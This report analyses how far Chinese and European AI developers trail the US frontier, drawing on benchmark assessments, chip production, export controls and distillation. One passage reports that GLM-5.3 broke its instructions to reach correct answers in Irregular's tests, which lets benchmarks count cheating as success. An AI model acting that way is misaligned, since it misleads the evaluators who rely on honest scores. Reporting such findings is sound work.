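| CTF-Archive (cybersecurity) | 71% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81% | 74% |
| PortBench (software, held out) | 78% | 44% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 96% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, held out) | 79% | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 96% |

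V4 Pro was within seven points of GPT-5.5 on six tests and more than 30 points behind on the other three. The eight-month figure depends heavily on those three, because the mathematics tests are now too easy to separate the two models. One of the three, CTF-Archive, is a set of hacking puzzles, and CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score from only some of them. The other two, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, are the held-out tests, whose tasks are not public. PortBench is CAISI's own test and asks a model to rewrite a program in another language. A few outside parties may have seen the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Developers can't easily prepare a model for tasks they haven't seen, so these two results deserve more weight than the close ones.

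On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, however, V4 Pro was about level with American models only two months old. CAISI says it committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not have chosen tests because V4 Pro did badly on them.

Whatever tests are used, the method gives each model a single ability score, so a model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking gets a score in between that describes neither skill accurately.

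Changes in the tests can also look like changes in the gap. In July CAISI judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, to be about level with GPT-5.2 from December 2025, which makes the gap six months. But the July report lists no test of abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's weakest areas, and leaving it out may explain some of the apparent narrowing from eight months to six. The prompt also affected scores. CAISI used one supplied by Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2's scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it.

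### The British estimate for cybersecurity

Britain's AI Security Institute looked only at hacking. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Both open-weight models it tested, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, are Chinese.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. The higher figure comes from a simulated attack on a company's network, where a model has to carry out many steps in order. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before it. Long tasks may reveal weaknesses that short ones don't, but the institute treats the long-task result as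 weaker evidence because it has fewer long tasks.

The results for V4 Pro show how much the choice of test matters even when the model stays the same.

| Tester | Tests | How far behind V4 Pro was |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, according to CAISI | Benchmarks the company chose | About 2 months |
| UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| UK AISI | Simulated network attack | More than 7 months |
| CAISI | Five domains | About 8 months |

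### Did Kimi K3 catch up?

Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. It ranked third on the index run by Artificial Analysis, a model-testing company, which revived the claim that China had caught up with the United States. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated that K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the US frontier on that index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's. The Epoch calculation used a preliminary score based on the first results.

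The first index gives 58 per cent of its weight to agent work and short coding problems, where K3 is strong. When the analyst extended each index's trend lines, Chinese models overtook American ones in late 2027 on one index and never did on the other. Forecasts that China will soon pass the United States may therefore depend almost entirely on the choice of index.

The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking ability. The results here come from their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), with some details from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

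| | Best US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on ExploitBench | 76% | 32% | 24% |
| Tasks where the model took full control of the target | 20 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| Average step reached in a 32-step network attack | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

ExploitBench scores how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. All 41 tasks involve V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. K3's overall cyber score came from these tasks alone because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited what the institutes could run. The sample is still large enough to establish a difference, since K3 would be unlikely to fail all 41 tasks if it could take full control in more than about 7 per cent of such tasks. The network attack result is less conclusive. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the best American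 models, but its true success rate could be as high as 45 per cent.

The institutes also switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. This was the right way to compare what the models can do, but ordinary customers don't get the unfiltered versions. K3 helped with the attacks without any such change, so for a member of the public who wants to break into a computer, the practical gap is much smaller than 76 to 32.

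The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 was so uneven. If Moonshot trained it partly on answers from Anthropic's Claude, which blocks advanced hacking requests, K3 would have had few hacking answers to learn from.

### Benchmarks that developers choose or models have seen

Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 points out, 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent work, and none tested cybersecurity.

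Scoring rules can also raise a model's score. According to Z.ai's notes on its next model, *GLM-5.3*, the company's ExploitBench score credits the model with everything it achieved on a task across three revisions. If each revision is a separate attempt, a model with a 40 per cent chance of success each time would succeed at least once 78 per cent of the time. Comparing that score with a rival's average from single attempts would be misleading.

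Contamination is harder to detect. It happens when test questions, or close copies of them, get into a model's training data, so that the model partly remembers the answers. *How far behind are open models?*, by the team behind WeirdML, a private test of machine-learning skills, estimated the effect. It set thresholds on each of 17 benchmarks, usually five percentage points apart, and counted the months between the first closed model to cross each threshold and the first open one. DeepSeek's R1, for example, crossed several thresholds 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview.

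Open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks. On private ones they were eight to ten months behind, and the results were nearly the same when the team counted only Chinese open models. This fits CAISI's experience with V4 Pro and suggests that public tests make Chinese models look better than they are. But some of the private tests probably exaggerate the gap. OpenAI paid for one of them, FrontierMath, and has access to most of its problems. Testers who want to keep their questions secret also tend to run Chinese models through third-party hosts, whose versions are sometimes faulty.

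The WeirdML team found that the gap had grown since January 2025, whereas UK AISI found that it had shrunk. Both could be right, because AISI's figures cover only hacking. American models do not always win on private tests either. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.1 beat the two-month-old Opus 4.6 on ten hacking scenarios that included flaws the testers had found themselves. Ten scenarios are too few to outweigh the larger studies, but Chinese models can still win on particular tasks while trailing by several months on average.

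### Can CAISI judge a rival's models fairly?

CAISI belongs to the same department that enforces American export controls, and it has political incentives to report either a large gap or a small one. A large gap would suggest that the controls work, while a small one would help officials who want stricter controls or more money.

CAISI's first report on DeepSeek, in 2025, had a hostile tone. NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, summarized it in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which said the models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. Later reports have been more even-handed. In May CAISI said that V4 Pro was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on most tests, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results to check that it was running the model properly.

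The best reason to trust CAISI's figures is that others have reached similar ones. UK AISI used different hacking tasks and also placed GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6. The two institutes work closely together, so AISI's result is not fully independent, but the WeirdML team is separate from both, and its private tests imply an even larger gap than CAISI's. However, nobody outside CAISI can repeat PortBench, because it is kept secret to prevent contamination.

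In August, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna complained in a letter to the Commerce Department that CAISI had stopped publishing results on how Chinese models spread Communist Party messages (Khanna, 2026). CAISI included such results in its report on Kimi K2 Thinking (CAISI, 2025), but the July report on GLM-5.2 has none. The omission doesn't affect the capability scores, but it suggests that what CAISI publishes may depend on more than technical judgement.

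### Does a lower price make up for a weaker model?

Measuring the gap in months leaves out cost, and Chinese models can be far cheaper. UK AISI compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.5 on hacking tasks that both solved every time. At advertised prices, Opus cost $12.50 a task and V4 Pro $0.28, about 45 times less. Where answers are easy to check, a user could run V4 Pro dozens of times for the price of one Opus attempt.

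CAISI found a much smaller price difference because it compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the American model it judged closest in both ability and price. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53 per cent below GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 per cent above it. This comparison is the fairer guide to China's price advantage, because a buyer who needs only V4 Pro's level of ability could choose GPT-5.4 mini instead. Neither comparison shows what the models cost their developers to run, since a developer can sell at a loss.

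### Models that nobody outside can test

Every measurement so far uses release dates, which can be months after a company finishes a model. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and offered it only to selected organisations, but its employees had been using a version since 24 February, according to the analyst scaling01. The analyst thinks American companies also test their models for safety more thoroughly, so release dates could understate their lead by another month.

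Chinese developers may hold models back too. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to test its safeguards. Two weeks hardly changes the estimate, but there is little public evidence about what other unreleased models Chinese companies have. The gap could become harder to measure if China restricts foreign access to its most advanced models, which the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says Beijing has reportedly considered.

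Policymakers also often want a different number from the one testers can give them. Testers measure how long ago the American frontier was where China is now, but a government deciding how long it has to prepare for a new danger needs to know when China will reach today's American frontier. That forward-looking gap will be longer if American progress has just sped up. In July, scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview's overall ability about 11 months after its announcement, or nearly nine months if the fastest Chinese companies kept up their pace, even though K3 was only about five months behind on the backward-looking measure.

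### The latest measurements, September to December 2026

On hacking, a Chinese model approached Mythos Preview much sooner. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August, just over four months after Anthropic's announcement. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete attacks on its own. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and sharing this ability doesn't mean the two models are equally good at it. But other testers also found a large improvement. Fasano and colleagues quote a CAISI assessment from 17 September that ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Japan's AI safety institute found in October that it was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

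Some of GLM-5.3's scores should be read with caution. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular in which the model broke its instructions to reach answers. A benchmark that checks only the answer would count these cases as successes.

On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded, based largely on GLM-5.3, that it was no longer safe to assume the United States had a six-month lead in cybersecurity. They are right if the gap is counted from Mythos Preview's announcement, which makes it about four months. The gap was nearly six months counting from the date Anthropic's employees began using the model. American companies had also released newer models by August.

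Z.ai said that GLM-5.3's hacking ability appeared as it trained the model on longer and more varied software work, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. That training may have improved its programming too, but recent evidence on general ability is scarcer. CAISI's September assessment covered only hacking, and in early December NIST listed no assessment of a newer Chinese model, so the agency's latest overall estimate is still the one from July, which put China six months behind.

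Broader estimates from the autumn vary widely. 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report from the Center for a New American Security, puts the gap at three to 12 months. Khanna's letter put it at potentially only three to six. In late November Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and an American crackdown on distillation. That would be a setback compared with the summer, but still less than Epoch's longest gap since 2023, which was 14 months.

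## Can a country without the best chips keep up?

China has come close so far. In the summer of 2026 its developers were about half a year behind the American frontier, although the United States had roughly seven times as much AI compute. Based on the number of chips alone, the expected lag would be nearly a year. Chinese developers made up some of the difference by renting American chips and training on the answers of American models, but by November both were becoming harder to do.

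### What goes into an AI chip

An AI chip combines a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculations, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory that feed it data. No single country makes all of it. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan using machines from the Dutch company ASML. The memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and from Micron in the United States.

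China has companies that do most of this work. Huawei designs chips, SMIC manufactures them and CXMT makes memory. But China has no equivalent of ASML's best machines, and Epoch AI doesn't expect one until after 2030. SMIC therefore has to print each fine layer in several passes on older machines, which is slower, costlier and riskier. SMIC's best mass-production process fits half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

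### What the United States restricts

The Commerce Department restricted sales to Huawei in 2019, then extended the controls to all advanced chips bound for China in October 2022. It tightened the limits a year later and added high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. It also controls exports of chipmaking machines.

The policy on selling finished chips to China has changed several times. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the rules, and China bought almost $18 billion worth before Washington began requiring a licence for it in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Washington lifted that restriction in July, but Beijing then restricted H20 imports.

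In December 2025 President Trump agreed to allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip. Officials had previously refused such applications by default, but since January 2026 they have judged them case by case, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Exports may not exceed half the computing power shipped to American customers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The rule, published in the Federal Register, also requires an independent laboratory to test every shipment. If Bessent is right that Chinese companies ordered few H200s, Beijing's policy may have limited sales more than these conditions did.

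Export controls did not stop Chinese developers from renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that exporters have needed a licence since 2023 to supply a Chinese-owned company in any country, but a Malaysian or Indonesian company could buy the chips and rent them to Chinese developers. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to end this. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, said the rule would bring remote access into line with the limits on physical shipments (BIS, 2026).

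Under the new rule, suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is about 750 H100s, counted across linked data centres. A cluster of that size would take about ten years to perform the 10²⁶ operations specified in President Biden's order, so nobody could train a frontier model below the limit, but a developer could still run small experiments.

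Morrison Foerster says that shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now also need a licence, unless the buyer is American-owned. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

### How far behind is Huawei?

Huawei is China's largest maker of AI chips. Epoch AI compares its output in 2026 with Nvidia's.

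| Estimates for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Total compute, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei produces less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia, though Epoch estimates the share at up to 6 per cent. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022.

Even this output depends on foreign parts. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign memory before the December 2024 controls took effect, and Epoch expects them to run out in 2026. About a third of Huawei's 2026 chips use stockpiled or smuggled memory, and half use a slower kind that suits only part of the work of serving users. Only 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory made in China. If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of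 Nvidia's through 2028.

More memory would help Huawei, but by 2028 Nvidia's chips will do far more calculation with each gigabyte. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Epoch calculates that Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, while Nvidia would probably make the equivalent of nearly 100 million in 2028.

Comparing chips by arithmetic speed is somewhat unfair to Huawei, because memory speed often matters more when a model is answering users. Measured by memory speed, Huawei's output of chips with Chinese memory would be about 3 per cent of Nvidia's output in 2028. Huawei also links thousands of chips into one system to make up for their individual weakness, but Epoch has too little evidence to judge how well the largest of these systems work.

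Software is a more immediate problem for training. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia after Huawei's engineers could not get a run to finish. DeepSeek now plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, but only to run its models for users, TechNode (2026) reports. That is about half of the 950DTs Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. Some Chinese companies do train on domestic chips. Meituan, best known for food delivery, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*.

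Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, gives an idea of how much computing capacity domestic chips can provide at one site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates from satellite images and other evidence that it holds 81,000 H100-equivalents, which is 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a larger Chinese campus, with 123,000 H100-equivalents, possibly used by ByteDance.

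Running at 40 per cent of peak speed, Horinger would need about 11 months to train a model on the scale of GPT-6 Astra, and the Ulanqab campus would need about seven. Colossus 2 could do it in a little over three weeks. China could therefore train a very large model on its own chips, but the model might be out of date by the time it was finished.

The Ulanqab campus should reach 388,000 H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2027. But the computing power of the largest site has been doubling every seven months, according to Epoch AI. If that continues, the campus will have only about an eighth as much computing power as the largest site by then.

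### How many chips were smuggled?

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about a third of all the AI compute in the country.

Epoch combined two methods to estimate how many AI chips have been smuggled into China. The first starts with court cases and news reports of diverted chips, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. This gives a middle value of about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the amount each probably sells, which gives a middle value of about 700,000.

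The two results are close, but both depend on guesses about how much smuggling investigators missed. In the first method, Epoch assumes they detected between 10 and 80 per cent of it. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the chips in the allegations. In one, US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. In the other, journalists reported that a Singaporean cloud company's data centres held tens of thousands fewer chips than it had imported. Most of the allegations were still unproven when Epoch published its estimate in April 2026.

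### What lag does compute alone predict?

A country with fewer chips can reach the leader's present level later, because better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result and because it keeps adding chips. Suppose the leader has R times the follower's compute, the compute needed for a result halves every h months, and the follower's stock grows by a factor of g each year. Then:

lag in months = log₂(R) / (1/h + log₂(g)/12)

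The United States has 72 per cent of the world's AI compute and China has about 10 per cent, so the ratio between them, R, is about 7.2. For the halving time, h, researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level in language modelling had halved about every eight months, with a range of roughly five to 14 months.

The follower has to increase its effective compute 7.2-fold, which takes about 2.85 doublings. Better methods provide one doubling every eight months, so the follower needs about 23 months if its stock of computing power stays fixed. If that stock also triples each year, as the world's roughly did in 2025, the follower needs about 11 months.

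| Growth of the follower's stock | Compute needed halves every | Predicted lag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 23 months |
| 1.5 times a year | 8 months | 16 months |
| 3 times a year | 8 months | 11 months |
| 3 times a year | 5 months | 9 months |
| 3 times a year | 14 months | 14 months |

Smuggling affects the predicted lag less than its scale suggests. Without the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, the ratio would be nearly 11 and the lag about 13 months, assuming the stock still tripled each year. At the top of Epoch's range, the lag would be about nine months.

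The calculation's weakest assumption is that a country's total stock of AI chips approximates the computing power a developer can use to train a model. Companies also use their chips to run models for customers, and no developer controls its country's whole stock.

The calculation also assumes that better methods reach both countries at once and that developers get the same share of a chip's rated speed from Huawei as from Nvidia. It is also doubtful that China can triple its stock of chips. Huawei's 2026 output would add only 44 per cent to the roughly 2 million H100-equivalents that China had at the end of 2025. Smaller Chinese chipmakers would bring the total to about 1.5 times the 2025 stock, so faster growth depends on imported or smuggled chips.

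DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said China trails the US by six to 18 months and blamed limited compute rather than talent (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*). His range fits the calculation, but his company's shortage of chips may influence his explanation.

### Why is the measured gap shorter?

If the stock triples each year, the six-month lag in CAISI's latest overall estimate implies that the leader has only about 2.9 times the follower's compute. Chinese developers are therefore doing about as well as if they had 2.5 times their share of the chips. Several things could explain this, and their effects multiply.

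The simplest explanation is that Chinese developers use a larger share of their compute to make models. In the 2025 accounts, Z.ai spent about 95 per cent of its compute budget on research and training and the rest on serving users, while Anthropic spent about 60 per cent on research and training. Z.ai's share was therefore about 1.6 times Anthropic's. If that were typical of the two countries, it would explain about half of the factor of 2.5. But the advantage could shrink if Chinese developers gained customers, because they would have to use more of their chips to serve them.

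Followers also need less compute for research, because they can skip many of the experiments that failed for the leader. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to four times the compute of its final training run. If the leader was at the top of that range and the follower at the bottom, the follower could make the same model with less than a third of the leader's compute. The real saving is probably smaller, because American companies now keep most of their methods secret.

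Chinese developers still publish their models, so they can learn from each other. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says DeepSeek spent less than $300,000 on the later training that turned its V3 model into R1. That figure leaves out the much larger cost of V3, but another developer could download V3 and start from the same point. In *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, Chow (2026) attributes much of China's progress to better algorithms and a strategy of "fast following".

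Chinese developers could look more efficient than they are because China's national total excludes the chips they rent, but the effect of renting is harder to assess. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* reports that cloud companies don't publish how much compute they rent to Chinese customers and may not track it. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that Moonshot recently cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. At the late-November rental price of about $7 an hour for a recent Blackwell chip, that would have paid for roughly 2,400 chips for a year, a useful number for a company like Moonshot but tiny by American standards.

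### How much does distillation help?

To distil a stronger model, a developer sends it many questions and trains its own model to imitate the good answers. This saves compute because a model learns hard tasks mainly from successful attempts. If a Chinese model solves a problem once in 100 tries, it needs about 100 tries to produce one success to learn from, while an American model that solves the problem half the time needs about two.

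Distillation can't replace the expensive first stage of training, because it adds skills to a model that has already been through that stage. It also works only on abilities that show in the stronger model's outputs, and it is a poor way to overtake the leader.

According to The News International, Anthropic said in September that it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude and linked them to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Developers need only millions of good examples for later training, so a campaign on that scale could help them a great deal. But the number doesn't show how many answers the companies received or used, and Anthropic competes with all three.

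Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) offers evidence that doesn't depend on American companies. Reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output. Beijing calls the accusations baseless. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, told DW in *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) that Kimi K3 owed much of its success to talent, infrastructure and resources. She also compared distillation to teaching students to pass tests, a comparison that would fit Chinese models' weaker results on private benchmarks.

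The best clue to distillation's value comes from DeepSeek. Its researchers estimated internally in October that their lag could grow from 3–6 months to nine if they lost distillation completely, The News International reports. The nine-month figure that Ahmed reported may come from this estimate. If the estimate is right, distillation shortens DeepSeek's lag by three to six months, and the lag without it would be fairly close to the 11 months predicted from compute alone. But the estimate is second-hand, and the match may be a coincidence.

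A country that relies on distillation also depends on the leader's pace. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what China can do with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States through smuggling, distillation and espionage. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies could catch up, but they would then have no stronger model to learn from. Today's gap is therefore a poor guide to how quickly China would advance on its own.

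### Do the controls slow China or speed up its chip industry?

The main evidence that the controls work is how far Huawei trails Nvidia. Epoch AI attributes much of Huawei's disadvantage to the restrictions on memory and chipmaking machines. The Council on Foreign Relations reached a similar conclusion using assumptions that favoured Huawei. It projected that even if Huawei doubled its output of AI chips each year, its compute relative to Nvidia's would fall from 5 per cent in 2025 to 2 per cent in 2027. Chinese developers' continued preference for training on Nvidia chips when they can get them also supports this view.

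Others argue that the controls gave Chinese companies a reason to buy domestic chips they would otherwise have avoided. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the shift to Huawei chips a "horrible outcome" for America, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. Huang has an interest in selling to China, but his concern is plausible. Developers who use Huawei's Ascend chips find faults in the software, and Huawei fixes them, which makes the chips more attractive to other customers. Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open-weight models, argues that scarcity also pushed Chinese developers towards efficient designs and open collaboration.

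These arguments apply to different controls. A ban on selling Nvidia's chips gives Huawei more customers, while restrictions on memory and chipmaking machines limit how many chips it can make for them. For the next few years memory is the tighter limit, so extra demand can bring Huawei money and experience but not much more output. Washington could in principle let Nvidia sell more chips to China to weaken demand for Huawei's while keeping the other restrictions, but this would immediately give Chinese developers more compute.

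Export controls may yet produce a stronger Chinese industry in the 2030s. Huawei plans to get around its manufacturing limits by stacking layers of logic circuits, which needs tools that the United States mostly doesn't control. It is trying the method in phones first and expects to use it in an AI chip in 2030, but Nvidia is expected to stack more advanced layers in 2028. It is hard to know how much of Huawei's progress the controls caused, because Beijing already wanted its own advanced chips in 2017.

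A government may accept a stronger Chinese competitor later in exchange for slowing China now if it thinks the next few years will be decisive. Export controls look less attractive if it expects the contest to last for decades.

### What changed in November 2026?

By late November the restrictions on rented chips and distillation seemed to be affecting Chinese developers. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month. It missed the date partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The new rule on rented chips could delay the model until early 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access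 to foreign compute.

Longer intervals between releases would widen the gap even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last. A developer's newest model is on average three months old if the developer releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one a year. Slowing from two releases a year to one would therefore add three months to Moonshot's average lag, although another Chinese company could release a model in between.

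The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the outlook similarly. But the evidence for delays comes largely from anonymous sources, and the rule was only a week old when The Business Times published its report. Z.ai also released an alternative, GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets the model match others three or four times as large.

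If Chinese developers lost all access to rented chips, smuggled chips and distillation, the calculation based on compute would estimate the gap more accurately. China's stock of chips would grow only as fast as Chinese factories allowed, and it would trail the US by about 16 months, two months more than the longest gap Epoch has measured since 2023. Efficient methods and a heavy focus on training would shorten that gap, but DeepSeek and its rivals would have to find more of those methods themselves.

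## Can the European Union keep pace?

The European Union can buy the American chips that Washington denies to China, but it has not bought many. Europe, including Britain and Norway, has about 5 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the continent's future with AI. The EU could afford a developer that follows the frontier, as Z.ai does in China. Leading the frontier would take far more money and political agreement than European governments have offered so far.

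The EU looks strong on several of the usual conditions for competing at the frontier. Its economy is about as large as China's, and Germany and France alone award more than half as many science and engineering doctorates as the United States. It is also home to ASML, the only company that makes the most advanced lithography machines. But ASML sells them mainly to chipmakers in Asia and the United States, and no factory in the EU makes advanced AI chips. ASML gives the EU some bargaining power, though the United States can also restrict the company's exports because the machines contain American technology.

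Europe's supercomputers also help less than their rankings suggest. *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (EuroHPC JU, 2026) places JUPITER, a German machine, among the world's ten most powerful. But Epoch AI found that Germany and France, long among the leaders in scientific computing, now play a marginal role in large AI clusters.

### What Draghi recommended

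The best-known diagnosis of Europe's weakness is *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024), which Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, wrote for the European Commission, the EU's executive. He found that only four of the world's 50 largest technology companies were European, and that European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. Venture capital funds in the EU raised 5 per cent of the world total, compared with 52 per cent in the United States and 40 per cent in China. European households save more than American ones, but little of that money reaches new companies, partly because each country still has its own capital market.

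Draghi called for an additional €750–800 billion of investment a year, between 4 and 5 per cent of the EU's output. A year later the European Policy Innovation Council, a Brussels research group, judged that the EU had fully carried out 43 of his 383 recommendations, or 11 per cent. That count gives a minor rule change the same weight as a single capital market, so it is only a rough guide to progress. But the EU had not adopted the hardest proposals, such as regular joint borrowing.

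### How much has the EU committed to AI?

In February 2025 the Commission announced InvestAI, a plan to "mobilise" €200 billion for AI. Private investors and companies had pledged €150 billion of this. The total included €20 billion for gigafactories, very large AI data centres that European developers, companies and universities would share.

The European Commission opened bidding for up to seven AI gigafactories in July 2026. Europe's most powerful existing AI centre has 25,000 advanced processors, according to Agence Europe. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) also gives chip numbers, and the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website, lists the funding limits.

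| | Smaller sites | Larger sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| Chips in the first phase | At least 25,000 | Up to 50,000 |
| Chips after expansion | At least 75,000 | At least 100,000 |
| EU money per site, first phase | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| EU money per site, second phase | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

If all seven sites went ahead, the EU would pay up to €1 billion in the first phase and €4 billion in the second. National governments must at least match these sums, and the Commission expects private investors to add more than €20 billion. But only the first €1 billion of EU money is firm, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). The rest depends on the EU budget that starts in 2028.

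Governments will promise to buy computing time from a site once it is running, rather than pay directly for its buildings or chips. This should make it easier for the owners to borrow. Open Future reports that the EU's purchases may not exceed 17 per cent of the cost of a site's computing equipment.

Even the full €30 billion, about $34 billion according to DW (2026), is less than the American hyperscalers are expected to invest in three weeks of 2026.

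### Would a gigafactory be large enough?

A site with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips would have the computing power of about 250,000 H100s, according to the conversion in Epoch AI's list of clusters. That is a little over a fifth of the current capacity of Colossus 2, the largest American site. All seven gigafactories together would have the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s, somewhat more than Colossus 2 has now.

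One finished site, running at 40 per cent of peak speed, could train a model on the scale of GPT-6 Astra in about three and a half months, but no developer would have the site to itself. If the EU and national governments bought a third of the computing time and gave all of it to Mistral, the same training run would take more than ten months, and none of the public share would be left for universities and start-ups.

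The sites will also open late. According to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), they will be selected in early 2027 and are expected to begin operating within 18 months, with only their first-phase chips required by then. If the largest American site keeps doubling in capacity every seven months, it will be about eight times as large by September 2028.

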